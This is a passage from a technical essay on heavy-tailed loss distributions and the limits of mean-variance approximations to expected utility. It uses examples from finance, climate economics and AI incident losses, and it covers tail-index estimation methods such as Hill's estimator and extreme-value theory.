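| Logarithmic | 97 single stocks, monthly | 0.995 |
| Logarithmic | 19 portfolios of five or six stocks, annual | 0.998 |
| Square root | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.999 |
| Exponential, b = 3 | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.949 |
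| Exponential, b = 5 | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.855 |
| Exponential, b = 10 | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.447 |

The exponential functions have the form −exp[−b(1 + R)], where a larger b means greater risk aversion. On the investment companies, the correlation was at least 0.997 for all the other utility functions tested, which included several powers of wealth and exponentials with b of 1 or less. The approximation was less accurate on the annual returns of single stocks, which vary more, but even a little diversification restored most of its accuracy.

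These results are strong for choosing among funds but weak as evidence about catastrophe, because the test assigned zero probability to any disaster that had not occurred in a fund's record. Louis Ederington later made the test harder by assembling 10,000 artificial years for each of 130 mutual funds, drawing four quarters at random for each year. This method can put several bad quarters in one year, but it can't produce a quarter worse than any on record.

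In *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984), Yoram Kroll, Levy and Markowitz let the investor choose among infinitely many portfolios instead of a short list. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* used historical security returns to compare portfolios chosen by mean and variance with those chosen by maximizing expected logarithmic utility, and found many of them "virtually identical".

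Markowitz also examined stock markets that had suffered extreme falls. He compared six ways of approximating average logarithmic utility on data that included real returns in Germany and Japan during the twentieth century. Three did quite well, including the formula centered on the mean, but the one centered on zero did not. This is better evidence than a record of American mutual funds, but it doesn't show that the approximation values disasters correctly. To avoid a 1-in-100 chance of losing 90 percent of their wealth, a person with logarithmic utility would pay 2.3 percent of it. The mean-centered formula gives 1.3 percent, which is too low by more than 40 percent. An error of one percentage point may hardly matter when comparing national stock markets, where ordinary good and bad years make up most of the difference, but it is large when the purpose of the decision is to avoid disasters.

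Borrowing can turn an ordinary fall in asset prices into a ruinous loss. Robert Grauer found in 1986 that the mean-variance approximation may do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios, and Markowitz acknowledges this limitation.

Whelan's paper of May 2026 puts the approximation on a firmer footing. Expanding around expected wealth creates a problem when an investor is choosing a portfolio, because expected wealth changes with the choice. Earlier derivations avoided this by assuming that risky assets earn hardly more than safe ones. Whelan expands instead around the wealth the investor would have by holding only the safe asset, which is the same whatever the portfolio. For one risky asset whose return exceeds the safe return by m on average, with standard deviation s, the best share of wealth to invest is approximately

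m / (ρ(s² + m²)),

where ρ is relative risk aversion, or wealth times absolute risk aversion (1 for logarithmic utility). If m is 5 percent, s is 20 percent and ρ is 3, the investor should put 39 percent of wealth into the asset, slightly less than the 42 percent given by the traditional formula m/(ρs²). With several risky assets, the proportions among them are exactly those of Markowitz's portfolio, and only the total amount changes.

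The derivation requires only a smooth concave utility function and finite moments, not quadratic utility or elliptical returns. Whelan then added the third-order term, which accounts for skewness, and recalculated the best portfolios using a century of American data. The share of stocks in a mix of stocks and bonds changed by less than two percentage points, and the shares of ten industries each changed by at most four.

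Whelan's July follow-up, *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets* (2026), compared the rule with the portfolio that would have maximized utility over the whole century. With one exception, the rule captured at least 95 percent of the possible gain over splitting the same investment equally. The exception was an investor with logarithmic utility choosing among ten industries, who would have held more than four times their wealth in risky assets and lost more than their entire wealth in at least one month. Whelan left this case out of the comparison because the utility of negative wealth is undefined, and explains that the rule does not account for how close a position is to ruin. This exception is more relevant to decisions about catastrophic AI losses than the 95 percent result.

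### Is strong aversion to large losses pathological?

The worst correlation that Levy and Markowitz found, 0.447, came from exponential utility with b = 10. They dismissed it because they considered such an investor pathologically risk-averse. This investor would prefer a certain gain of 10 percent to a coin flip between no gain and a blank check, which Markowitz illustrates with a gain of a billion percent. Any certain gain above 6.9 percent would be enough. Few people have such preferences, and Markowitz, Reid and Tew later ran a survey to measure how much people value a blank check.

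This is a good reply about investing, but it concerns gains, and someone may care intensely about catastrophic losses without having odd views about gains. Suppose a person's utility is the b = 10 exponential below their current wealth and logarithmic above it, joined so that the slope doesn't jump. They would prefer the coin flip to a certain 10 percent gain as soon as the check was worth more than 21 percent of their wealth, which is an ordinary preference. But they would rank pure losses exactly as the "pathological" investor does, and the approximation would be just as inaccurate for them.

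One could still object that their fear of losses is excessive. They would pay 9.1 percent of their wealth, or 18 times the average loss, to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing half of it. The mean-variance formula gives only 1.7 percent. For a company, 9.1 percent would be a remarkably high insurance premium. It is less clearly unreasonable if the loss includes deaths or the collapse of essential services, but this would need its own argument, and the blank check doesn't settle it either way.

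Large enough losses cause the same failure at a smaller b, because exponential utility depends only on b multiplied by R, apart from a constant factor. For an investor with b = 3, the correlation was 0.949 with the actual returns. It would fall to the same 0.447 if every return were three and a third times as large, so that a 20 percent loss became a 67 percent loss. Mean-variance analysis can therefore suit an investor's preferences at moderate stakes but not at very large ones. Even logarithmic utility, which nobody in this debate considers pathological, gives a large error when a 90 percent loss is possible.

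Markowitz challenges critics who prefer other measures of risk, such as expected shortfall, to either explain why they reject expected utility or show that their measure approximates it better than variance does. The earlier example of system A, with its coin flip, and system B, with its 1-in-100 disaster, suggests that whether expected shortfall does better depends on what share of the worst losses it averages. The average of the worst 1 percent of losses is $2 million for A and $9.9 million for B, so A correctly ranks as less risky. The average of the worst 10 percent is $2 million for A and $1.8 million for B, so B wrongly ranks as less risky, as it does under variance.

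## Does the approximation hold when losses are Pareto, stable or extreme-value?

Levy and Markowitz argued that a mean and a variance are enough to approximate expected utility for any approximately quadratic utility function, whatever the distribution of outcomes. They tested this on historical investment returns, whereas Samartzis and Pittis (2022), in *On The Equivalence Of The Mean Variance Criterion And Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, simulated outcomes from extreme-value and stable Pareto distributions. With Z as the return on wealth, log(a + Z) and (1 + Z)^a were almost quadratic in these simulations. The exponential −exp(−a(1 + Z)) and the negative power −(1 + Z)^(−a) were not, under either distribution. Samartzis and Pittis conclude that the set of approximately quadratic functions is too narrow.

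The utility functions for which the approximation fails are broadly the more risk-averse ones. Relative risk aversion is 1 for the logarithm of wealth, 1 − a for the positive power and 1 + a for the negative power. For the exponential, it equals a at the starting level of wealth, so an exponential investor with a above 1 is more cautious there than a logarithmic one. The approximation is therefore least reliable for people who worry most about large losses.

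How much this implies for AI incidents depends on the kind of tail and whether it consists of gains or losses. The variance counts large gains as risk, so the approximation makes a gamble with a long tail of gains look too bad. It usually makes a gamble look too safe if the long tail consists of losses. Log(a + Z) is also undefined when Z is −a or less, so a favorable result for the logarithm can't extend to unbounded losses.

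Skewness can make rankings by mean and variance unreliable even without a heavy tail. Samartzis and Pittis also generated pairs of options from skew-normal distributions, which are bell curves with one side stretched. The mean-variance rankings disagreed with the preferences of some risk-averse investors, which counts against the more hopeful reading of Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer's result.

### A guarantee that lapses

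The Taylor approximation comes with a limit on its error. For some point ξ between μ and X, the exact utility is

U(X) = U(μ) + U'(μ)(X − μ) + ½U''(μ)(X − μ)² + (1/6)U'''(ξ)(X − μ)³.

If |U'''| never exceeds M, the error in expected utility is at most M/6 times the average of |X − μ|³. For a Pareto loss, that average is infinite when α is 3 or less. The $1 million example with α = 2.5 has a finite variance, but its error bound is infinite, so the bound doesn't show that the error is small.

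The error can be small even when the upper limit on it is infinite. Suppose that U'' and U''' are both bounded, as they can be for someone to whom every further dollar hurts equally once a loss is big enough. Write X = μ + hZ, as in Samuelson's argument about shrinking risks. One can apply the cubic limit to small deviations and a quadratic one to large deviations. If α is between 2 and 3, the total error shrinks at least as fast as h^α, which is faster than the variance term, h². The approximation therefore becomes accurate for small enough risks, but the guarantee improves slowly. Halving h halves the guaranteed relative error when the third moment is finite, but cuts it by only 29 percent when α is 2.5 and 7 percent when α is 2.1.

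When α is between 1 and 2, the formula fails in the opposite direction. The same person's expected utility is finite, but the infinite variance makes the approximation minus infinity. A risk manager would never see this in data, because the variance of a sample is always finite.

### Exponential utility and unlimited losses

With exponential utility, a loss of L multiplies disutility by exp(κL), where κ is absolute risk aversion. Expected disutility is therefore proportional to the average of exp(κL). Under a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the probability of a loss falls like a power of its size, while exp(κL) grows exponentially. The contribution of losses of size L to the average shrinks until L reaches (α + 1)/κ and then grows without limit, so the average is infinite, however small κ is.

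The average of exp(κL) is also infinite for the lognormal, even though all the lognormal's moments are finite. This is because the logarithm of its density falls like the square of ln L, which is eventually far slower than κL rises. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, defines a fat tail as one that makes this average infinite. His definition therefore includes the lognormal, whose tail does not follow a power law.

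In the earlier α = 2.5 example, the mean loss is $1 million. If κ is 0.1 per million dollars, which is the caution about small gambles that logarithmic utility implies for someone with $10 million, the turning point is a loss of $35 million. The table shows what the decision-maker would pay to avoid one incident if the calculation treats every loss above a cut-off as equal to the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Exact willingness to pay | Mean-variance estimate |
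|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.02 million | $1.02 million |
| $50 million | $1.07 million | $1.03 million |
| $100 million | $1.80 million | $1.03 million |
| $200 million | $56 million | $1.04 million |
| $1 billion | $815 million | $1.04 million |

The mean-variance estimate is excellent for the first row but useless for the last. Only 1 incident in 359,000 causes losses above $100 million, so a record of a few thousand incidents would probably contain none, and the approximation would look accurate on it.

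No sensible organization would pay $815 million to avoid a risk with an average cost of $1 million, so one could fairly read the last rows as an argument against using exponential utility for losses this large. But anyone who rejects it needs another rule for judging how bad a billion-dollar loss is, and the mean and variance don't provide one.

Among extreme-value distributions, expected exponential disutility is always finite for the Weibull type, which has an upper limit on losses, and always infinite for the Fréchet type, which has a power-law tail. For the Gumbel type, whose tail falls exponentially, it is finite only if κσ is below π/√6, or about 1.28, where σ is the standard deviation. The approximation deteriorates well below that limit. When κσ is 0.1, the decision-maker would pay 0.052 standard deviations more than the average loss to avoid the risk, and the approximation gives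 0.05. When κσ is 1, the true figure is 0.97 and the approximation gives 0.5.

### Logarithmic and power utility near ruin

For logarithmic and power utility, whether the approximation holds depends on how close a loss can come to total ruin. Consider a firm with $10 million that faces one incident from the α = 2.5 example. The loss has a 1 in 1,134 chance of being $10 million or more. Even if bankruptcy caps the loss at $10 million, the firm then has nothing left, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Expected utility is therefore also minus infinity, so in theory the firm would pay almost everything it has to avoid the risk. The mean-variance formula estimates that it would pay only $1.04 million.

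That comparison is a rather unfair test of the formula, because few owners regard bankruptcy as infinitely bad. In a milder case, losses can approach ruin but never reach it. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a model in which the inverse of remaining consumption has a Pareto tail. To apply this to wealth, let R be the share left after a loss, and suppose the chance that R falls below x is x^k. With k = 3, the average loss is 25 percent of wealth. The chance of losing more than 90 percent is 1 in 1,000, and of losing more than 99 percent, 1 in a million.

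The average of R^(1−ρ), where ρ is relative risk aversion, is k/(k + 1 − ρ). It is finite only if ρ is below k + 1, which is 4 here.

| Utility | Relative risk aversion | Share of wealth the person would pay | Mean-variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| √R | 0.5 | 26.5% | 26.2% |
| ln R | 1 | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| −1/R | 2 | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| −1/R² | 3 | 42.3% | 31.5% |
| −1/R^2.9 | 3.9 | 69.1% | 32.8% |
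| −1/R³ | 4 | everything | 33.0% |

The order matches the simulations by Samartzis and Pittis, in which the approximation does well for the square root and the logarithm and badly for the negative powers. All six people face the same distribution, which has a finite mean and variance. The approximation fails for the last of them because their utility falls faster near ruin than the probability of getting there does.

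*Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments* (Jondeau and Rockinger, 2006) discusses when the infinite Taylor series converges to the true utility. For exponential utility it converges at every level of wealth, but for power utility it converges only for wealth between zero and twice its mean. Pure losses seem to meet this condition easily, since a firm that loses a quarter of its wealth on average can never end up with twice its mean wealth. Every positive R in the table is inside the range. But a convergent series can still need many terms when wealth is near zero, and mean-variance analysis stops at the second-order term. The averages can also fail to converge even when the series converges at every level of wealth, as happens for exponential utility with lognormal losses.

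Adding terms for the third and fourth moments can help when returns are far from normal. Jondeau and Rockinger compared portfolios of regional stock indexes, large American stocks and emerging markets. Using only mean and variance gave nearly the best portfolio when returns were slightly non-normal, but could give a much worse one when they were strongly non-normal. In those cases, a four-moment rule gave a portfolio almost as good as the best one.

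The remedy has limits for heavy-tailed losses. The fourth moment of a Pareto loss is finite only if α is above 4. Even where all the moments exist, as in the table, two more terms may not be enough. For −1/R², they raise the estimate from 31.5 to 34.9 percent, but the true figure is 42.3 percent. Jondeau and Rockinger also cite examples in which an extra term makes the approximation worse.

### Ranking stable risks without a variance

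An infinite variance does not always prevent a simple ranking. In the 1960s, after Benoit Mandelbrot proposed stable distributions for price changes, Eugene Fama and Paul Samuelson worked out how to choose portfolios under them. Samuelson's 1967 *Efficient Portfolio Selection for Pareto-Lévy Investments* keeps Markowitz's procedure but minimizes "dispersion", a scale parameter of the stable distribution, instead of variance.

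The method relies on the fact that stable distributions keep their shape when added. Suppose several independent investments have symmetric stable returns with the same α, between 1 and 2, and scales c₁, c₂ and so on. A portfolio with shares w₁, w₂ and so on has a stable return with the same α and the scale

(w₁^α c₁^α + w₂^α c₂^α + …)^(1/α).

All portfolios therefore differ only in location and scale. If two portfolios have the same mean, every risk-averse person whose expected utility is finite prefers the one with the smaller scale. At α = 2, the formula gives the usual rule for standard deviations.

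Using the scale parameter leads to different choices. If two investments have the same mean but one has twice the scale of the other, the safest mix under the normal distribution has 20 percent in the riskier one. With α = 1.5, that share falls to 11 percent, because large moves dominate the risk and the riskier investment produces most of them.

This is a counterexample to the idea that infinite variance makes rational choice impossible, but requiring finite expected utility excludes many utility functions. Any utility that falls faster than the α-th power of the loss has an expected value of minus infinity under a symmetric stable law. This rules out exponential utility and quadratic utility, the one function for which mean and variance always suffice when they exist.

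All the options must also share one α. If one AI system has losses with α = 1.4 and another has α = 1.8, the first has more losses above a high enough threshold, whatever the two scales are. Sornette, Simonetti and Andersen (1998), in *"Nonlinear" covariance matrix and portfolio theory for non-Gaussian multivariate distributions*, call the restrictions behind this theory rather stringent. They also show that minimizing a portfolio's variance may often increase its large risks. Their analysis covers tails fatter than normal but thinner than a power law, so this problem can arise even when variance is finite.

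*Quadratic Approximations of the Portfolio Selection Problem* (*Management Science*, 1977) derives quadratic approximations for choosing a portfolio when the means and variances of returns are both infinite. Samuelson's 1970 theorem had required finite moments.

For example, suppose an investor with logarithmic utility puts a share w of their wealth into an asset that pays G dollars per dollar invested, where G is never negative and has an infinite mean, and keeps the rest in cash. Expected utility is the average of ln(1 − w + wG). Its slope with respect to w is the average of (G − 1)/(1 − w + wG). This ratio stays between −1/(1 − w) and 1/w no matter how large G becomes, so the slope is finite for any w strictly between 0 and 1. The second derivative is finite too. Expected utility is therefore close to a parabola for small changes in w, even though G has an infinite mean.

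Calculating the coefficients of that parabola requires the whole distribution of G and the utility function. The mean and variance of G cannot serve as the coefficients because they are infinite. In this case, the tail that makes them infinite also consists of gains, which the logarithm compresses, while the investor can lose no more than the amount invested. So a quadratic approximation can work even when moments are infinite, but this does not justify a report that gives only a sample mean and a sample variance.

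### The dismal theorem

So far this section has treated the distribution of losses as known. In a 2009 article on climate change, Weitzman studied what happens when people have to learn it from limited experience. Averaging loosely over 22 studies and adding a rough allowance for the release of natural greenhouse gases, Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 percent, and above 20°C at about 1 percent, if policy tightens only gradually. Weitzman calls these figures "wildly uncertain", but the article's theorem does not depend on them.

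Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with present consumption equal to 1, and let Y = ln C. If relative risk aversion is ρ, the marginal utility of future consumption is C^(−ρ), or exp(−ρY). Apart from a discount factor, the average of exp(−ρY) is the amount of present consumption people would give up for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. If Y is normal with a known standard deviation s, this average is finite, and much of the economics of discounting uses the resulting formula.

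Now suppose nobody knows s. People start from a prior that favors no particular scale and update it with n observations. Averaging the normal distribution over the remaining uncertainty about s turns it into a Student-t. Its center looks almost the same, but its tail now follows a power law in Y. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law, so the average of exp(−ρY) is infinite for every finite n.

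As losses grow, marginal utility can rise faster than probability falls. Suppose the chance that consumption falls by a factor of exp(y) or more declines like 1/y¹⁰ for large y, and let ρ be 2. Moving from a 99 percent loss of consumption to a 99.9 percent loss multiplies y by 1.5, so the probability falls by a factor of 58, while marginal utility rises by a factor of 100. From 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the probability falls by a factor of only 18, while marginal utility again rises by a factor of 100.

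Weitzman credits the example to John Geweke, who examined power utility with lognormal consumption in 2001. According to Nordhaus's summary, expected utility is finite for every ρ when people know the mean and variance. When they must learn both by Bayesian updating, it is infinite for every ρ except 1, which is logarithmic utility. Weitzman's calculation still diverges at ρ = 1 because it uses marginal utility, and under a Student-t distribution the average of exp(−Y) is infinite even when the average of Y is finite.

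To avoid the infinity, Weitzman sets a floor D under consumption, tied to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe. With ρ = 2, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption if civilization is valued per person at 100 times annual consumption, a typical value for one statistical life, and 0.1 percent if it is valued at 1,000 times. By the dismal theorem, average marginal utility rises without limit as this value does, for any fixed amount of evidence. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer may then depend heavily on the floor's level, which nobody knows how to set.

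### Which assumption does the work?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to the 2010 paper, marginal utility must grow without bound as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must fall too slowly to offset that growth. A fat tail alone is not enough, as the table of six utility functions illustrates.

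Nordhaus finds the first condition unrealistic. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. People accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. This is a strong objection to the infinity but a weaker one to Weitzman's main point, since a floor replaces the infinity with a finite number that depends on where the floor is set.

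How much the floor matters depends on how likely the evidence makes a fall to that level. Suppose Y follows a Student-t distribution centered on zero, with ten degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1, so that changes of about 10 percent are ordinary. The chance of consumption falling below 1 percent of its present level is then about 3 in 10 trillion. Multiplying that chance by a marginal utility of 10,000 gives 3 billionths, which is negligible. The floor would have to be near one ten-billionth of present consumption before it mattered much. But if the chance of reaching a 1 percent floor were 1 percent, the chance Weitzman gives to warming above 20°C, the product would be 100. With the same chance of reaching a 0.1 percent floor, it would be 10,000.

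The theorem's infinity therefore depends on both the lack of a floor and a tail too fat to offset that lack. When a decision has a plausible floor, the probability of getting near it matters far more than the mathematical form of the tail beyond it. Weitzman partly agrees, accepting that conventional analysis works when evidence is plentiful relative to the value at stake.

Nordhaus also tried to limit the tail directly, using ice-core records of temperature and carbon dioxide from the past 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the estimated relationship overstates the gas's effect on temperature, so Nordhaus treats it as an upper limit of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already pointed out, in response to such proposals, that limiting temperature does not limit the harm it causes.

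As a further test, Nordhaus fitted a power law to disastrous falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent k was 4.2 for falls of more than about 15 percent and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for falls of more than 70 percent. Using a round value of k = 3, Nordhaus concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which seems higher than people normally display.

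That threshold is one too high. The formula treats k as the power in the probability density, but the estimates are for the cumulative probability, whose power is larger by one. With k = 3, marginal utility already has an infinite average at a risk aversion of 3. For the most severe disasters the threshold is about 2.4, not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. The data still don't establish that the theorem applies, but they are less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. (Expected utility itself remains finite up to a risk aversion of k + 1.)

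For comparing options, Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem does not include policy choices. If nothing can deflect the worst asteroids, their probability is irrelevant to what we should do, however much it lowers expected utility. Similarly, a catastrophe that is equally likely with either of two AI systems gives no reason to prefer one. The catastrophe matters to the choice if one system makes it more likely, but the mean and variance of losses may not reveal which system does.

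In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman observes that Nordhaus's own climate model uses power utility with ρ = 2. He argues that if this function gives absurd results near zero consumption, then the model's conclusions also depend on a doubtful choice of function. Many damage functions fit the mild warming economists have studied but diverge enormously from one another at high temperatures. Weitzman says the quadratic form is popular because it is familiar and convenient.

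Both economists limit where the theorem applies. Weitzman confines it to risks that could affect nearly everything people have, because people's exposure is limited when a risk touches only a small part of their wealth. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is a limited risk of this kind. Nordhaus thinks climate change probably does not meet the theorem's conditions, and lists other events whose tails deserve attention, including earthquakes, financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

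## How are tails estimated, and what do a sample mean and variance miss?

Nobody knows the tail index of AI incident losses, so a risk manager has to estimate it from a record of past losses. The record is least informative about the losses that matter most, because it has no data on losses larger than any yet recorded.

### What lies beyond the largest recorded loss

In a record of n independent losses, the largest is typically near the 1-in-n loss, which for a Pareto distribution is n^(1/α) times the minimum. Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, give the example of 10,000 draws with a scale of 1. The largest is around 450 if α is 1.5, and around 100 million if α is 0.5. (This is only a rough guide, since 63 percent of records contain something larger than the 1-in-n loss.)

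Losses above a level K contribute a share (x_m/K)^(α−1) of a Pareto distribution's mean. If K is the typical largest loss, that share is n^(−(α−1)/α). For the second moment, which is the average squared loss, the corresponding share is n^(−(α−2)/α). With 1,000 incidents:

| Tail index α | Typical largest loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of the mean beyond it | Share of the second moment beyond it |
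|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 16 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 10% | second moment infinite |
| 1.1 | 534 | 53% | second moment infinite |

In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) averages the hidden share over all possible records, which gives slightly lower figures, such as 51 percent instead of 53. For 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, the hidden part of the mean is only 0.3 percent of a standard deviation, about a tenth of the ordinary sampling error.

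A heavier tail increases the expected size of a record-breaking loss, but not the chance that the next loss will break the record. As Taleb points out, that chance is 1/(n + 1) after n losses for any continuous distribution. If the record is K, Pareto losses that break it average αK/(α−1), where α is the tail exponent. That is three times K when α is 1.5 and eleven times K when α is 1.1.

### Why the sample mean is usually too low

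If α is above 1, the sample mean is correct on average across many records. But most records lack the largest losses, so their means are too low, while a few contain an enormous loss and have means that are far too high.

Suppose losses have a minimum of $10,000 and α is 1.25, so the true mean is $50,000. In a record of 1,000 incidents, the largest loss is typically about $2.5 million. In Taleb's simulations, the sample mean falls below the true mean in about 80 percent of such records. But about 1 record in 100 contains a loss above $100 million, which alone adds more than $100,000 to the sample mean, making it more than twice the true mean.

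Collecting more data improves the sample mean slowly. When the variance is finite, halving the mean's typical error takes about four times as many incidents. When α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks like n^(−(α−1)/α), where n is the number of incidents, so halving it takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many: 8 times at α = 1.5, 32 times at α = 1.25 and 2,048 times at α = 1.1. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, shows that stable distributions follow this rate exactly, while for Pareto losses the error shrinks more slowly at first and gradually approaches this rate as n grows.

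The same paper overstates how much a heavy tail with finite variance slows learning. It states that 543 observations from a Pareto distribution with α = 3 are needed to match the precision of 30 normal ones with the same average deviation from the mean. The average error of a sample mean can't exceed its standard deviation, which for this Pareto distribution is 0.866/√n times the minimum loss, so 114 observations are certainly enough. The paper's own definition and convergence rates imply that about 70 are needed.

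The variance is harder to estimate than the mean. Squaring a Pareto loss gives another Pareto loss with half the tail index, so estimating the second moment when α is 2.5 is as hard as estimating a mean when α is 1.25. In the earlier $1 million example, about 80 percent of records of 1,000 incidents therefore understate the second moment, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data. If the largest loss in such a record is the typical $9.5 million, the sample standard deviation will be about $670,000, compared with the true $894,000.

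If α is below 2, the sample variance does not converge to a finite value as the record grows. At α = 1.5, it typically doubles each time the record becomes eight times as long. The sample mean grows at the same rate when α is 0.75.

### Two limit theorems

Extreme-value theory offers another approach, which is to model only the largest losses and extrapolate from them. Two theorems justify this.

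The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the source of the three extreme-value types, which a single formula covers. If the largest loss M of n has a limiting distribution, then for a suitable shift d and scale c, which may depend on n,

P((M − d)/c ≤ z) → exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)).

A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, a negative ξ gives the Weibull type, and the limit as ξ approaches zero, exp(−e^(−z)), is the Gumbel type.

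If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the largest of n losses is below x only if all n are, which has probability (1 − (x_m/x)^α)^n. When x is z times the typical largest loss, x_m n^(1/α), this probability equals (1 − z^(−α)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−z^(−α)), a Fréchet distribution, as n grows. With α = 2.5, the largest loss has a 16 percent chance of being more than twice its typical size.

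Using only the maximum wastes most of the data. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns every loss above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amount by which these losses exceed u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale that depends on u. For an exact Pareto loss the formula holds at every threshold above the minimum, with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. For most other distributions it becomes accurate only as u rises, and the theorem doesn't specify how high u must be. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that normal data approach their limit of ξ = 0 so slowly that in practice a fit gives a negative ξ.

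### Fitting the tail above a threshold

To use the second theorem, an analyst picks a threshold, subtracts it from each larger loss, and finds the ξ and σ that make those excesses most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. If a share p of incidents exceeds u, the estimated 1-in-N loss is

u + (σ/ξ)[(Np)^ξ − 1].

In the $1 million example, about 49 of 1,000 incidents exceed $2 million. With the true values, ξ = 0.4 and σ = $800,000, the formula gives the correct 1-in-1,000 loss of $9.5 million.

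An analyst would have to estimate those values from 49 losses. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Here it is 0.2, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.8. This includes an exponential tail at one end and an infinite variance at the other. If σ stays fixed, an estimate one standard error too low puts the 1-in-a-million loss at $33 million, and one that is one standard error too high puts it at $873 million. The true figure is $151 million. (Errors in σ usually offset part of this, because a sample that gives too high a ξ tends to give too low a σ.)

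The variance becomes infinite when ξ reaches 0.5. An estimate of ξ = 0.4 would be two standard errors below that point only with about 800 losses above the threshold, or 16,000 incidents in all. A company with ten incidents a year would need 1,600 years to collect that many.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the moment formula ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²), where m and s² are the mean and variance of the excesses. The result is always below ½, so the formula can't detect an infinite variance. The earlier formula that derives α from a mean and a standard deviation has the same limit.

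### The Hill estimator on ten losses

If the tail is known to follow a power law, a simpler method is available. Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator takes the k largest losses, divides each by the next largest loss u, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The average estimates ξ, and its reciprocal estimates α:

α̂ = k / Σ ln(x_i/u).

Suppose the ten largest losses in a record, in millions of dollars, are 9, 3.6, 2.5, 2, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05, and the eleventh is 1. The natural logarithms of the ten largest are 2.20, 1.28, 0.92, 0.69, 0.53, 0.41, 0.26, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.05. They add up to 6.61, so α̂ is 10/6.61, or 1.51.

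The standard error is about α̂/√k, here 0.48, so a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4. The ten losses are therefore compatible with an infinite mean, a finite mean but infinite variance, or a finite mean and variance.

The estimator is less sensitive to a single loss than the average is. If the largest loss were $90 million instead of $9 million, the average of the ten losses would rise from $2.5 million to $10.6 million, while α̂ would fall only from 1.51 to 1.12.

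This makes it possible to estimate a mean indirectly, by estimating α and calculating αx_m/(α−1). *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* argues that the sample mean cannot properly estimate the mean of a very heavy one-sided tail, because rare events determine the true mean. In the example with a true mean of $50,000, all 1,000 losses are exactly Pareto, so the standard error of α̂ is only 0.04. Estimates of α within two standard errors of the true value give means between $40,000 and $69,000. This is a large improvement on the sample mean, but it depends on the power law continuing far beyond the largest recorded loss.

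Hill's estimator also changes when a constant is added to every loss. Adding a fixed $1 million handling cost to each of the eleven losses raises α̂ from 1.51 to 2.36, even though the true tail index is unchanged.

### Where does the tail begin?

Using more losses reduces random error but may include some that don't belong to the tail. In the ten-loss example, using only the top five gives α̂ = 1.39, and using only the top three gives 1.30. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) describes choosing how many losses to use as a major bottleneck in applying extreme-value theory.

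Analysts often plot α̂ or ξ against the number of losses used and look for a flat stretch. These plots are often jagged, and neighboring estimates share most of their data, so a flat stretch is weaker evidence than it seems. Analysts also plot the average excess over u against u. For a generalized Pareto tail, this plot should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), but Chen and Wang warn that this test fails when the mean is infinite.

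Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. They apply many of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. The methods based on fitting a generalized Pareto distribution give similar estimates of the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years, from 108 to 125 millimeters. Estimates from those based mostly on Hill's estimator range from 48 to 348 millimeters. The 48-millimeter estimate is clearly too low, since about 45 days in the 139-year record were wetter.

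Most loss distributions change gradually from their ordinary range to their tail, so there may be no correct threshold. Belzile and Davison suggest having at least 20 losses above the chosen threshold as a practical minimum. They also report that maximum likelihood does worse when ξ is 0.5 or more, though they say such tails are rare in applications. They may be rare in rainfall data, but Chen and Wang list many financial and insurance losses with ξ near or above 1, so risk managers can't assume they will avoid such tails.

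### Power law or lognormal?

Hill's estimator returns a tail index whether or not the data follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) explains that the estimator uses only the geometric mean of the losses. Ten identical losses of $1.94 million would therefore give the same tail index, 1.51, as the ten losses in the example.

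Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman propose a three-step procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. The first step is to fit α for each possible threshold and keep the threshold at which the fitted curve is closest to the data, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves.

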